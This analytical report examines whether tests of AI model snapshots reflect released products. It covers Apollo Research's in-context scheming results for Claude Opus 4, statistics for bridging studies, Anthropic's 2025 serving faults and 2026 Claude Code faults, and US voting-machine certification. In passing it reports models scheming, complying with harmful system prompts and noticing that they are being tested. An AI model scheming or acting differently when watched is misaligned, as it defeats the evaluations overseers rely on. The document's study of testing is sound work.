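Apollo Research later tested the released model, and its *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* compares that model with the early snapshot on seven tasks. Without a strong push toward a goal, the released model schemed about half as often overall, a statistically significant drop. It schemed less on five tasks and more on one. When the prompt said that only the goal mattered, it schemed less on four tasks and more on three, and the overall rate did not change significantly.

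Anthropic's expectation was therefore only partly right. The extra training helped in the more ordinary setting, but there is little sign that it helped under strong pressure. Even in the ordinary setting, the released Opus 4 schemed more often than any Claude Sonnet model Apollo had tested.

Apollo Research also remained unsure whether its original advice had been adequate or too cautious, because it had not known how Anthropic had trained the snapshot or which safeguards would surround it, and its scenarios were artificial. It suggested that it would have been better to ask Anthropic to investigate the cause and do more safety training before deployment. This is close to what happened, except that the original testers did not check the result before the release.

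### Which version a system card describes

OpenAI's December 2024 system card for o1, a public report on the model and its tests, described tests on two versions. Outside experts tried to provoke harmful behaviour (red-teaming) in a near-final snapshot, which OpenAI also tested for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI ran most of its other safety tests on the version it released. It argued that the earlier results still applied because the later training had only improved how the model followed formats and instructions.

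This claim of comparability relies on what the developer meant to change, with no published comparison of the two versions. Better instruction-following can carry risks, as Claude Opus 4's deference to system prompts showed. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that, in xAI's automated audit, Grok 4.20 violated policy in 32% of scenarios in which the system prompt encouraged misuse, compared with 16% for Grok 4. xAI calls this a side effect of following system prompts better.

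More recent system cards usually state that their results come from the final version, with exceptions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 states that every evaluation refers to the publicly available version unless otherwise specified. It also states that some examples of behaviour come from earlier snapshots, and that many of the tests for dangerous capabilities used whichever snapshot scored highest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a similar statement about final snapshots.

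| Model | The developer's own tests | What outside testers received |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (December 2024) | Near-final snapshot for dangerous capabilities, released version for most other safety tests | Near-final snapshot |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Final version unless stated; scores from any snapshot counted toward the decision on safeguards | Early snapshot, in Apollo's case |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Final version unless stated; highest-scoring snapshot for many dangerous capabilities | Two snapshots in turn, in Apollo's case |
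| Grok 4.20 (April 2026) | Final version unless stated | Early snapshot |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Final versions unless stated | Different versions, with or without training against harmful answers |

Outside testers often work on a version that the public never uses, while the developer tests the final one itself. For example, xAI gave outsiders an early snapshot of Grok to test its refusals and look for deception and scheming, but the model card doesn't report what they found.

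Even results from the final snapshot may describe only some of the configurations in which a model is deployed. Customers can run Grok 4.20 as a single agent or as several agents working together, and xAI mostly tested the single agent. It has no multi-agent result for its test of lying under pressure, because that test replaces system prompts and so interferes with the agents' instructions. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but different safeguards. Anthropic labels each result with the configuration it tested, and found that the model handled harmful requests better with its chat service's system prompt than without it.

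The same arrangement continues in the newest Claude models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as one underlying model with two sets of safeguards. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed their system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and found no meaningful differences between the card's opening section and those of earlier cards. That section of the Fable 5.1 card contains the promise about final snapshots.

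Some of the information here about OpenAI and Google comes from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a collection of public statements about outside testing. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, a person spot-checked the results, and the page includes advice to check the original sources. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested two pre-release snapshots of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Google gave outside testers a February 2024 snapshot of Gemini 1.5 Pro.

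### Why developers test early

Developers who tested only the finished model would learn about its faults when fixing them is most expensive. Tests of snapshots by Anthropic and Apollo revealed the problem with Opus 4's system prompts while there was still time to train the model further. Anthropic also had specialists report their findings to the training team, so the tests were part of development as well as a check on it.

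A snapshot can also pose risks before release, because the developer's staff may use it internally for months and someone could steal it. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. When OpenAI released it, the company described measures to secure the development and internal use of such models, including encrypting snapshots. A company needs to know what a snapshot can do before it can decide how well to guard it.

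Early tests also include versions that the developer never intends to release. Anthropic makes "helpful-only" snapshots, which lack the training to refuse harmful requests. If a normal model declines to explain how to make a weapon, testers can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or has been trained to refuse. They can find out by giving the same request to a helpful-only snapshot.

### The worst result across several snapshots

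Anthropic found that some snapshots of Claude Opus 4 were strongest at questions about weapons and others at hacking or autonomous work. For its decision on safeguards, it collected all the scores from every snapshot, including the final candidates, with the highest score for a dangerous capability being the worst result.

One argument for counting the highest score among a model's snapshots is that small differences in training can hide a capability without removing it. If one snapshot can complete a dangerous task and the next fails, the knowledge is probably still in the weights, and a user might recover it with better prompts or a little more training. Counting the highest score also makes the result depend less on which snapshot the developer happened to test.

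Developers have to test the final version. Suppose a developer tests four early snapshots but not the final version. Even if capability did not tend to rise or fall during training, the final version would be the most capable of the five about one time in five. If capability tends to rise with training, as developers intend, the final version would be the most capable more often.

Taking the highest score from several snapshots also tends to overstate a model's ability. Suppose five snapshots would each solve half of all possible tasks of one kind, and each attempts 100 of them. Chance will spread their scores by about five points around 50%, and the highest of the five will average about 56%. This error is acceptable when deciding on safeguards because it makes the developer more cautious. It would be misleading in an advertisement because the company would be presenting a lucky score as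 typical.

The worst result across all snapshots is less useful for assessing a model's tendencies than for assessing its capabilities. Training can remove a tendency to follow harmful instructions, and with Opus 4 it largely did. If Anthropic had reported the worst rate, readers would have concluded that the released model complied with almost every request to sell sham medicine. A developer needs to measure tendencies on the version it releases, in the configuration people will use.

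### No significant difference is not equivalence

When a developer can't repeat every test on the final version, it can compare the old and new snapshots on some of the tests, as drug companies do after a manufacturing change. How the developer interprets the results matters a great deal.

Suppose a developer puts 1,000 prompts to the snapshot that passed its safety tests, and 2% of the answers are harmful. It trains the model further and puts another 1,000 prompts to the new snapshot, and 3% of the answers are harmful. Before the comparison, it had decided to accept a change of less than 2 percentage points in either direction. The 90% confidence interval for the difference is

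(*p*₂ − *p*₁) ± 1.645 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*],

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates and *n* is the number of prompts for each version. With 1,000 prompts each, this is 1 ± 1.15 points, or about −0.15 to 2.15.

The interval includes zero, so the developer could truthfully report no significant difference. But it also extends past 2 points, so the test was too small to rule out an increase that the developer had decided in advance would be unacceptable.

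| Prompts | 90% interval, in percentage points | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 for each version | −0.15 to 2.15 | No | Not shown |
| 4,000 for each version | 0.43 to 1.57 | Yes | Yes |
| The same 1,000 for both versions | 0.27 to 1.73 | Yes | Yes |

With 4,000 prompts for each version and the same rates, the interval is half as wide. The new snapshot is now measurably worse than the old one, but it also counts as equivalent because the difference is within the agreed margin and so too small to matter.

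The last row shows how to get a clear answer with less testing. If the developer runs the same 1,000 prompts on both snapshots, prompts on which they agree add almost no uncertainty. Suppose 15 prompts produce a harmful answer from both snapshots, 5 from only the old one and 15 from only the new one. The rates are still 2% and 3%, but the difference depends only on the 20 prompts where the snapshots disagree, so the interval is narrow enough to show equivalence.

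The result also depends on whether the margin was sensible. A margin of 2 percentage points would let the rate of harmful answers double from 2% to 4%. At a service that receives a million such prompts a day, that would be 20,000 more harmful answers daily. A developer who tests with ordinary traffic might need a much smaller margin than one who tests only with deliberately harmful prompts, which are rare in normal use.

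The Opus 4 card offers a real example, though it compares two models instead of two snapshots of one. Anthropic gave each model tens of thousands of clearly harmful prompts. Claude Opus 4 answered harmlessly 98.43% of the time (± 0.30 points), and its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, 98.96% (± 0.22). The new model was worse by 0.53 points, ± 0.37 if the margins of error are independent. A tester using an equivalence margin of 1 point would call the two models equivalent, even though the rate of harmful answers rose by about half, from 1.04% to 1.57%.

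The average also did not show where the increase came from. Anthropic attributed it partly to the new model's greater ability in biology, one of the fields where a harmful answer could do the most damage. When the company reran the biology prompts with its new safeguards on, the safeguards blocked all the harmful answers, and the overall rate of harmless answers rose to 98.76%. A bridging study therefore needs a separate margin for each of the most dangerous subjects, and enough prompts in each subject to test whether the results fall within that margin.

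Apollo compared the two Opus 4 versions under strong pressure and found no significant change in the overall rate of scheming. But it had not defined how small a difference would count as equivalent, so the result does not show that the extra training left the behaviour unchanged. The first row of the table has the same limitation.

### When developers can simply repeat the tests

A developer could avoid the statistical work of showing that two versions are comparable by rerunning every test on the final version, since an automated AI test, unlike a clinical trial, may take only hours. Anthropic already does much of this, and generally repeated its evaluations on every snapshot of Claude Opus 4.

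The objection is mostly right for automated tests. A developer that has the computers and the test files has little excuse for not running the tests again before release.

Some automated tests become unreliable from one snapshot of a model to the next. Early versions of Opus 4 sometimes referred to invented instructions from an AI safety experiment, because the training data included about 150,000 published transcripts from it. Anthropic corrected this by training the model on the experiment's prompts with better answers. It then concluded that it could no longer rely on tests related to that experiment, as it had for earlier models. A good score after such training may show only that the model has learned those prompts.

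A more capable model may also notice that it is being tested. Some of Apollo Research's scenarios included files that supposedly held a model's weights, and newer models checked the file sizes and saw that they were implausibly small. Others noticed wrong dates, and Apollo had to fix the scenarios. If a final snapshot behaves better than an early one, testers have to consider whether the model has improved or has become better at recognising the test.

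Tests that need people are much harder to repeat. Anthropic tested how much Mythos 5.2 could help with dangerous biology by giving participants difficult tasks with a 16-hour limit. In the system card passages that Mowshowitz quotes, 13 of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in another said they could not have finished in time without the model. If each participant worked the full 16 hours, the two scenarios took 512 hours of their time, not counting grading.

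A developer who paid to run the study on two snapshots of a model would still learn little about small changes between them. If 13 of 16 people gave a particular answer about the first snapshot, and 13 of another 16 gave it about the second, the 90% interval for the difference would run from about −23 to +23 percentage points. The second group would have to be new, since people who had already done the task would be faster the second time. Some of the teams also had problems with the software around the model, so a repeat with better tools could give a different result even if the weights were identical.

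Expert red-teaming can't simply be rerun on the final model, because red-teamers use each answer to decide what to try next instead of following a fixed set of prompts. A developer can save the attacks that worked on an early snapshot and try them on the final model. This will show whether those attacks still work, but not whether later training has introduced new weaknesses.

Outside testers may also have too little time to repeat anything. The timelines that Claude Opus 4.6 compiled include these periods:

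| Model | Tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (September 2024) | METR, an AI evaluation group | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days, with an earlier snapshot |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

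The table includes only cases with a published period, so they may not be typical. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most such tests, which is longer than any period in the table.

Apollo received one snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo decided that the experiments it needed would take too long to develop, and gave no formal assessment. In a period that short, each new snapshot takes time away from testing.

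Developers could reduce the differences between the tested and released models by finishing the training that affects a dangerous subject before they begin the slow tests with human participants on that subject. If they train the model further, they can rerun all the automated tests and use a bridging study to judge whether the results from the human tests still apply. The bridging study would need to measure something that predicts those results, such as how well each snapshot of the model performs the individual steps of the participants' task. Without such a measure, developers would have to repeat the human tests or tell readers that they tested a different version.

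## Claude in 2025 and 2026: faults with unchanged weights

In April 2024, users were complaining that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that tens of thousands of identical servers loaded the same unchanging file and ran the same software. "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen," he wrote, as quoted by Willison (2024), a programmer who blogs about AI. Clinton was more or less arguing that there is no gap between the tested product and the one in use when a developer serves exactly the snapshot it tested from servers it controls.

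Claude got worse for some users in August and September 2025 and again in March and April 2026. Both times, Anthropic found the causes outside the weights. The 2025 faults were in the serving stack, and the 2026 faults were in the deployment configuration of one product, the programming assistant Claude Code.

### Three faults in the serving stack

Anthropic sells access to Claude through its own API and two cloud services, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Claude runs on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, each of which needs its own software adjustments. In *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), Anthropic traces that summer's complaints to three overlapping faults and denies that it ever lowers quality to cope with demand.

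The longest-lasting fault was in routing. On 5 August, some ordinary requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going by mistake to servers that Anthropic was preparing for requests of up to one million tokens. The misrouted requests were at first 0.8% of all Sonnet 4 requests, and they got worse answers, for reasons not given in the postmortem. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to its load balancing, which spreads requests among servers, and accidentally misrouted many more short requests. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

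The routing was also "sticky", meaning that a follow-up message usually went to the same server as the one before it. One programmer could therefore get a long run of bad answers while a colleague noticed nothing. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. These users send many requests, and even at a rate of 0.8% per request, somebody who sent 45 independent requests would have had a 30% chance of reaching the wrong kind of server at least once.

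On 25 August Anthropic introduced a different fault, a wrong setting on its TPU servers. An optimisation meant to speed up text generation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters in the middle, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. In its first public notice, which Willison (2025) quotes, Anthropic said the problem lasted 56.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.1 and blamed a rollout of the serving software.

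The remaining fault came from a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip. Claude writes one token at a time, choosing at random among the more likely candidates, so the server must first identify them. In December 2024 Anthropic had noticed that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most likely token. The model calculated probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler set some steps to run with 32-bit numbers, so steps that should have identified the same token as most likely sometimes identified different ones. Anthropic added a workaround.

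In late August 2025, Anthropic deployed a rewrite that dealt with the mismatch and removed the workaround, which was no longer needed but had also been hiding a second bug. To save time, the servers used an approximate method of finding the likeliest tokens, which was supposed to make mistakes only among the unlikely ones. For some batch sizes and model configurations, it returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the bug appeared or disappeared depending on whether engineers had their debugging tools switched on. Anthropic eventually replaced the approximate method with an exact one and accepted a small loss of speed.

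| Fault | Models and dates | Share of requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4, from 5 August; first fix on 4 September | 0.8% at first and 16% in the worst hour; at most 0.18% on Bedrock and under 0.0004% on Vertex AI |
| Unlikely tokens given high probability | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25 to 28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August to 2 September | Not published; none on Bedrock or Vertex AI |
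| Compiler bug | Haiku 3.5, late August to early September; Opus 3, until 12 September; possibly Sonnet 4 | Not published; none on Bedrock or Vertex AI |

For customers, these faults closely resembled manufacturing variation. Two people could send the same prompt to the same model on the same afternoon and get answers of different quality, although Anthropic had not intended any difference. Outside hosts had made comparable mistakes with Kimi K2, but here the developer was running its own model.

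However, each fault can be traced to a deliberate engineering change, such as changing a setting or removing a workaround. It is as if a factory had retuned a machine and one part in a hundred then came out wrong. An inspector who tracked only changes to the model would have found none. Effective change control would also have had to cover load-balancing settings and compiler options, which few people outside the company would think of as part of Claude.

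### How many requests would have caught the routing fault

Suppose a tester had sent random requests to Sonnet 4 that August and could recognise every affected answer. The tester would have needed ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.008) = 373 requests for a 95% chance of catching the fault when it affected 0.8% of requests, and 18 when it affected 16%, by the same formula that gave 59 kettles. A tester who stopped at 59 requests in early August would have had a 38% chance of seeing the fault.

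Those figures assume that an affected answer is recognisably wrong, and most were probably not. The table shows how quickly the figures grow without that assumption. Anthropic introduced the routing fault on 5 August and deployed a fix on 4 September, a delay that would look negligent if the assumption held.

| Share of requests affected | Every affected answer is recognisably wrong | One affected answer in ten is | The tester has only a benchmark score |
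|---|---|---|---|
| 16% (worst hour) | 18 | 186 | About 1,000 |
| 0.8% (early August) | 373 | 3,744 | About 400,000 |
| 0.18% (peak on Bedrock) | 1,663 | 16,642 | About 7.8 million |

The last column uses invented but plausible numbers. A healthy model fails 30% of the benchmark's tasks, and affected requests fail 60% of the time. If 0.8% of requests are affected, the overall failure rate rises from 30% to 30.24%. Detecting that increase with 95% probability and a 5% risk of false alarm takes about 400,000 answers, even if the tester knows the normal failure rate exactly.

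The Thai and Chinese characters belong near the easy end of the table, since a simple program can detect them, and Anthropic has added such a check to its deployment process. The routing fault belongs near the hard end. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. If the model writes a faulty line of code and repairs it after a failed test, the benchmark records a success.

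Other circumstances made the search harder. Because of the sticky routing, 373 messages in one long conversation would have counted for little more than a single request, so the tester would have needed 373 separate conversations. Anthropic's privacy rules restrict engineers' access to conversations that users have not reported, so the engineers often couldn't look at the bad answers. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the company had no clear way to match them to recent changes and did not immediately suspect a routine adjustment to load balancing.

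Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, credits detailed user reports with helping to isolate the faults. Every day, millions of people sent far more requests than any test team could, and each knew what a normal answer looked like for their own work.

### Replaying the random choices

Most of the difficulty comes from randomness. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, remove much of it by replaying the random choices. Many servers pick a token by adding random noise to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. If a checker knows the seed from which the server generated the noise, it can repeat the choice on a trusted installation and calculate

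*δ* = (*ℓ*ᵦ + *T*·*g*ᵦ) − (*ℓ*ₐ + *T*·*g*ₐ),

where a is the token the service returned, β is the token the trusted installation would have picked, *ℓ* is the model's score for a token, *g* is the noise and *T* is the temperature. If the two tokens are the same, *δ* is zero. On correct installations more than 98% of tokens matched.

Karvonen and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, cite the 2025 faults as a reason for such checks. They simulated a bug that chose 1% of tokens at random from the 2 or 32 most likely, regardless of the probabilities the model gave them. On a small Llama model, the method detected both versions of the bug from modest amounts of text. On a larger Qwen model, the average of *δ* couldn't separate the two-token version from harmless differences between chips, but giving more weight to rare large deviations made this possible.

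The checker needs the weights, so only Anthropic, or someone it trusts with them, could run this on Claude. Outsiders can use the change-detection method of Chauvin and colleagues, which needs only the tokens that a service returns. It works best on a change that affects every request. A fault in 0.8% of requests can shift the frequency of any given answer by at most 0.8 percentage points, and detecting that shift on a prompt with two equally likely answers would take about 42,000 requests. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) proposes reading token probabilities instead, which is sensitive enough to reveal a single step of extra training. But many services don't disclose those probabilities, and a fault in the final choice of token might not alter them. According to the same paper, third parties leave most model APIs unmonitored because the older methods cost too much.

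### Three changes to Claude Code

In Claude Code, the model reads and edits a programmer's files and runs commands. Users began to complain about Claude Code in March 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) attributes the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The changes also affected two related products but not the API, so anybody testing the same models through the API during those weeks would not have found these faults.

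On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because Claude sometimes thought for so long at high effort that the program appeared to have frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks and much faster answers. Anthropic judged the decline acceptable and explained the change in a message in the program, but users disagreed. They could have switched back to high effort, but most kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible. The company reversed the change on 7 April.

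On 26 March Anthropic released an update to Claude Code that was meant to save money on interrupted sessions. With each new message, Claude Code sends the model the conversation so far, including Claude's earlier reasoning. The servers keep a processed copy for a while so that the next message costs less, and discard it if the user stops sending messages. When a user returned after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the old reasoning once, leaving less text to reprocess. Because of a bug, it deleted reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest block. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier edits, and users described it as forgetful and repetitive.

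The deletions also meant that the servers' saved copies no longer matched the conversation. Anthropic believes this is why some users used up their limits faster than expected, even though the change was meant to cut costs. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

On 16 April, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and added length limits to the system prompt. Claude was to write at most 25 words between tool uses and at most 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy, and several weeks of internal testing of the limits had found no harm from them. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a wider set of evaluations, removing lines of the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limits on 20 April.

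These were changes to deployment configuration, and each reached everyone who used the product in the relevant way. The caching bug was unintended, but it was in every copy of the update. Unlike with the server faults, sampling more users at random would have been an inefficient way to find it. A tester would not have seen the bug in 59 fresh sessions, or even 59,000, but could have found it in a single session interrupted by a lunch break.

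Users had trouble seeing the pattern because the changes overlapped. From 26 March to 7 April, a user might have had the lower effort, the caching bug, both or neither, depending on their settings and habits. At first, Anthropic could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback.

### Why the tests missed the caching bug and the 3% drop

The update with the caching bug had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and a period of use by Anthropic's own staff. Many employees were using a different build from the public one. Even tests of public builds mostly failed to reproduce the bug, because an unrelated change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It later ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty update. Given the surrounding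 code, the reviewer found the bug when using Opus 4.7 but not when using Opus 4.6.

The length limits are a more ordinary case, since a 3% drop is about the size of the noise in tests of this kind. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several AI programming agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks without changing anything. Each agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Runs of the same task usually diverged within the first 1% of a session, and one early difference in wording could lead to a different search and then a different outcome.

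Scores from repeated runs typically had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. If a change lowers the true score by 3 points and the developer runs the old and new versions once each, the difference will be statistically significant only about 29% of the time. Four runs of each version raise the chance to about 80%. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that the same chance of detecting a 2-point drop requires nine runs of each version, and a 1-point drop requires 36.

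The computers that run a test can affect the score as much as the prompt does. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports a 6-point gap on one programming benchmark between the test environments with the most and the least computing resources. A developer that compares a new prompt's score with last month's, without keeping those resources the same, could easily miss a 3-point loss or see one that isn't there.

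The 3% drop is fairly weak evidence of how much a line in a system prompt can do. Anthropic did not publish the evaluation's name or a margin of error, or say whether 3% means percentage points or a proportion of the earlier score. It also found the drop in one of several evaluations, and anyone who runs 20 evaluations at the usual 5% significance level should expect about one false alarm. Chance is a less likely explanation because the drop appeared in two models. Withdrawing the limits was reasonable anyway, since complaints were coming in.

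InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes* (2026) describes a user's audit that was close to field sampling. Stella Laurenzo examined 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from reading the code first towards editing it straight away. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in her report, but the symptoms fit the causes Anthropic identified. Records of real work include the long pauses and half-finished tasks that test suites tend to leave out.

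### Anthropic's remedies as change control

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised evaluations that more reliably distinguish working installations from broken ones, and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers, which is field sampling by the maker. A software engineer quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) objected that the company seemed to lack ordinary unit tests, which automatically check a small piece of code whenever it changes, and was relying even more on evaluations instead. The objection is fair for the compiler bug, because a program could compare the approximate method's plainly wrong results with the right ones. It is weaker for the routing fault, which appeared only in the traffic between servers.

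The 2025 measures would not have prevented the problems of 2026, which arose in the software above the API. The earlier measures may have helped rule out other causes, since Anthropic could immediately confirm that its API and servers were sound. Its April 2026 measures look much more like industrial change control.

| Measure announced in April 2026 | Nearest industrial practice | Use against the 2026 problems |
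|---|---|---|
| More staff use the exact public build of Claude Code | Testing a specimen that represents production | Limited for the caching bug, which most command-line sessions hid in public builds too |
| A broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt | Retesting after a design change | Good for the length limits, because a wider set of evaluations found the drop |
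| Tools for reviewing and auditing prompt changes | The record of changes | Makes it easier to connect a complaint with its cause |
| Soak periods and gradual rollouts for changes that might reduce intelligence | Field sampling, before most customers have the new version | Good for all three, if somebody recognises the risk beforehand |

In a gradual rollout, a developer gives a change to a small share of users and increases the share in steps if nothing goes wrong. A soak period is the minimum time the change must run at one step before the next, so that slow or rare problems have time to appear. Because the old and new versions run at the same time, a holiday or bad publicity affects both, and the developer can attribute a lasting difference between them to the change. If the developer releases the change to everyone at once, it can only compare results from before and after the release.

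Suppose a service has a million sessions a day, 2% of sessions normally lead to a complaint, and a change raises this to 2.4%. The developer needs about 11,600 sessions on the new version for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. That takes a little over a day if 1% of users have the change, and nearly 12 days if 0.1% have it. The developer therefore has to choose the size of the first step and the length of the soak period together. The soak period also has to be long enough for the fault to appear, and a rollout that lasted less than an hour could not have revealed the caching bug.

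In 2025 Anthropic was already deploying changes to small "canary" groups first, but the three faults still got through. The routing fault shows one way this can happen. It was rare at first, and a separate change made it common more than three weeks later. Watching the first change for a day or two would have given little warning that the fault would reach 16%.

The new rule also depends on how each change is classified. Every change to the system prompt now gets the broad evaluations, but soak periods and gradual rollouts apply only to a change that "could trade off against intelligence". Lowering the reasoning effort obviously qualifies. The caching update is a much less obvious case, since its purpose was to save money on idle sessions. Boeing's engineers had similarly described their changes to MCAS as minimal. A safer rule would stage every change by default and require engineers to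 justify exceptions, though this would slow releases somewhat.

The other difference from the procedure for cars is that Anthropic makes all of these decisions itself. No authority has to approve a new system prompt, and the April measures do not require Anthropic to notify people who have published test results for the product. One commenter quoted by InfoQ thought it deceptive to change the prompt after publishing benchmarks that used an older one. Anthropic rejected the charge that it had not been open, telling Fortune (2026) that it had documented the causes in full. The charge and the reply can both be right, because the documentation came after the complaints. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, a page for developers, is now much more cautious than Clinton's answer in 2024. It warns that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change behind a fixed model name,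 and that behaviour occasionally shifts slightly as a result.

### Answer quality and dangerous capabilities

All of this evidence concerns the quality of answers. Neither postmortem reports that a fault made Claude more willing to give harmful help or disabled a safeguard, and neither reports testing for either effect. The safety evaluations Anthropic normally runs before a deployment did not detect the 2025 faults, but that may only mean the faults did not affect safety.

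As far as anyone has reported, the faults made Claude less able, so tests of dangerous capabilities on an installation without them would have erred on the safe side by overestimating the product in use, as the December scores did for o3. The correction of 7 April made Claude more able by restoring high effort as the default, and Opus 4.7 later had an even higher default. An evaluator who tested Claude Code at its default setting in mid-March would have underestimated the product in use on 12 April, four days before Opus 4.7 arrived, even though the model was the same.

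The methods that worked here would also be much less reliable for detecting safety faults. Both times, users noticed that their work was going badly and complained. A person who receives dangerous instructions that a filter should have blocked has no reason to complain, so a gradual rollout that relies on complaints would miss the fault. To catch a weakened safeguard, the developer has to send harmful requests to the live service, often enough to find a fault that may affect fewer than one request in a hundred.

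## US voting machines: certified software checked by hash

US election officials can check the software on their voting machines by comparing its hash with that of the version a laboratory tested. This software can be copied as exactly as AI weights can, yet officials have kept these checks, which suggests that exact copying does not make it unnecessary to check individual products. Anthropic's customers cannot do the same check because they cannot inspect the files on its servers.

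The US Election Assistance Commission (EAC), a federal agency created in 2002, certifies voting systems, which include ballot scanners, touchscreens for marking ballots and the software that election offices use to program them. Federal certification is voluntary for makers, though some states require it.

### From source code to certificate

Under the Election Assistance Commission (EAC)'s *Voting System Testing and Certification Program Manual Version 3.0*, the maker picks an accredited laboratory and can't replace it without the EAC's consent. The laboratory writes a test plan for the EAC to approve, reviews the source code, tests the system against federal guidelines and tries to break into it. The EAC already required break-in tests, and Congress has now made them a legal condition of certification, according to the Election Assistance Commission (2026).

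People review source code, but a voting machine runs executable code, which a compiler produces from it. A maker could show the laboratory one program and ship another. The laboratory therefore compiles the code itself in a "trusted build", which the maker may watch:

1. It wipes a computer, installs the tools for the build and records a hash of the result.
2. It confirms by hash that the source code is still what it reviewed, loads it and hashes the combination.
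3. It compiles the executable code, makes installation disks and hashes both.
4. It installs the executable code on the system under test before testing ends, and hashes every voting system file on each device.

No "final" build follows this one, so the laboratory has run the same files that customers will receive. The laboratory deposits the source code, executable code, installation disks and hashes with the EAC. The maker must also supply a tool that lets officials show that a machine in use is unmodified. Before the EAC issues the certificate, the maker and the laboratory sign a letter, under penalty of law, stating that all these steps have been completed.

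A trusted build shows how a file was produced, which a hash of AI weights does not. A laboratory could do the same for an AI model only by running the training itself. That would cost about as much as the developer's own training run and produce different weights, so the developer would have to release the laboratory's weights instead of its own.

### Who approves a change

The EAC has four procedures, depending on what the maker wants to change.

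| Procedure | When it applies | Evidence | Who decides | New version number? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New certification | The system has never passed tests against the current guidelines | Full tests of hardware and software | EAC | Yes, with few exceptions |
| Modification | Any change to existing components that isn't minor, such as a new model of scanner | Tests of the change, of the parts it affects and of the whole system working together | EAC, after the laboratory's report | Yes |
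| Minor change | The change doesn't affect counting, accuracy or security, and the laboratory can review it in under about 100 hours | The maker's explanation and the laboratory's written reasons, with tests if needed | Laboratory, then EAC | No |
| Emergency modification | A state can't hold an imminent federal election without the change | Whatever tests time allows, and the rest after the election | EAC, if the state's chief election official supports the request | Temporary waiver only |

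Minor changes used to be called "de minimis", Latin for something too small to matter. An Election Assistance Commission list includes two typical examples from 2010, new casters and a new plunger pin for a steel ballot box. In a notice on software changes, the commission (2019) explained that it had previously used the category mainly for hardware because a software change often requires a new build.

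A voting machine maker can propose that a change is minor, but it needs the laboratory's endorsement and the EAC's written approval before making it. This is stricter than the procedure for car software updates, in which the carmaker makes the initial decision about whether an update affects the approval. Using an unapproved change in the field is grounds for decertification. However, the rules don't limit the number of minor changes, so they offer little protection against the kind of combined effect that Boeing failed to anticipate.

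A minor change doesn't need a new version number, so two machines with the same version number can run different software. If they do, their software hashes will differ. The laboratory must send the EAC new hashes for every software module that a minor change alters.

### Checks on machines in use

The Election Assistance Commission says quality depends on both design and consistent manufacturing. Its certification tests cover the design, and it makes the manufacturer primarily responsible for production. Its rules are therefore another counterexample to the premise that industrial rules mainly guard against production variation.

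The EAC audits factories at least once every two years, with at least 24 hours' notice. It can also check whether machines in use have the certified configuration, but only if the state or local election authority invites or permits it. European authorities, by contrast, must test a minimum number of cars every year.

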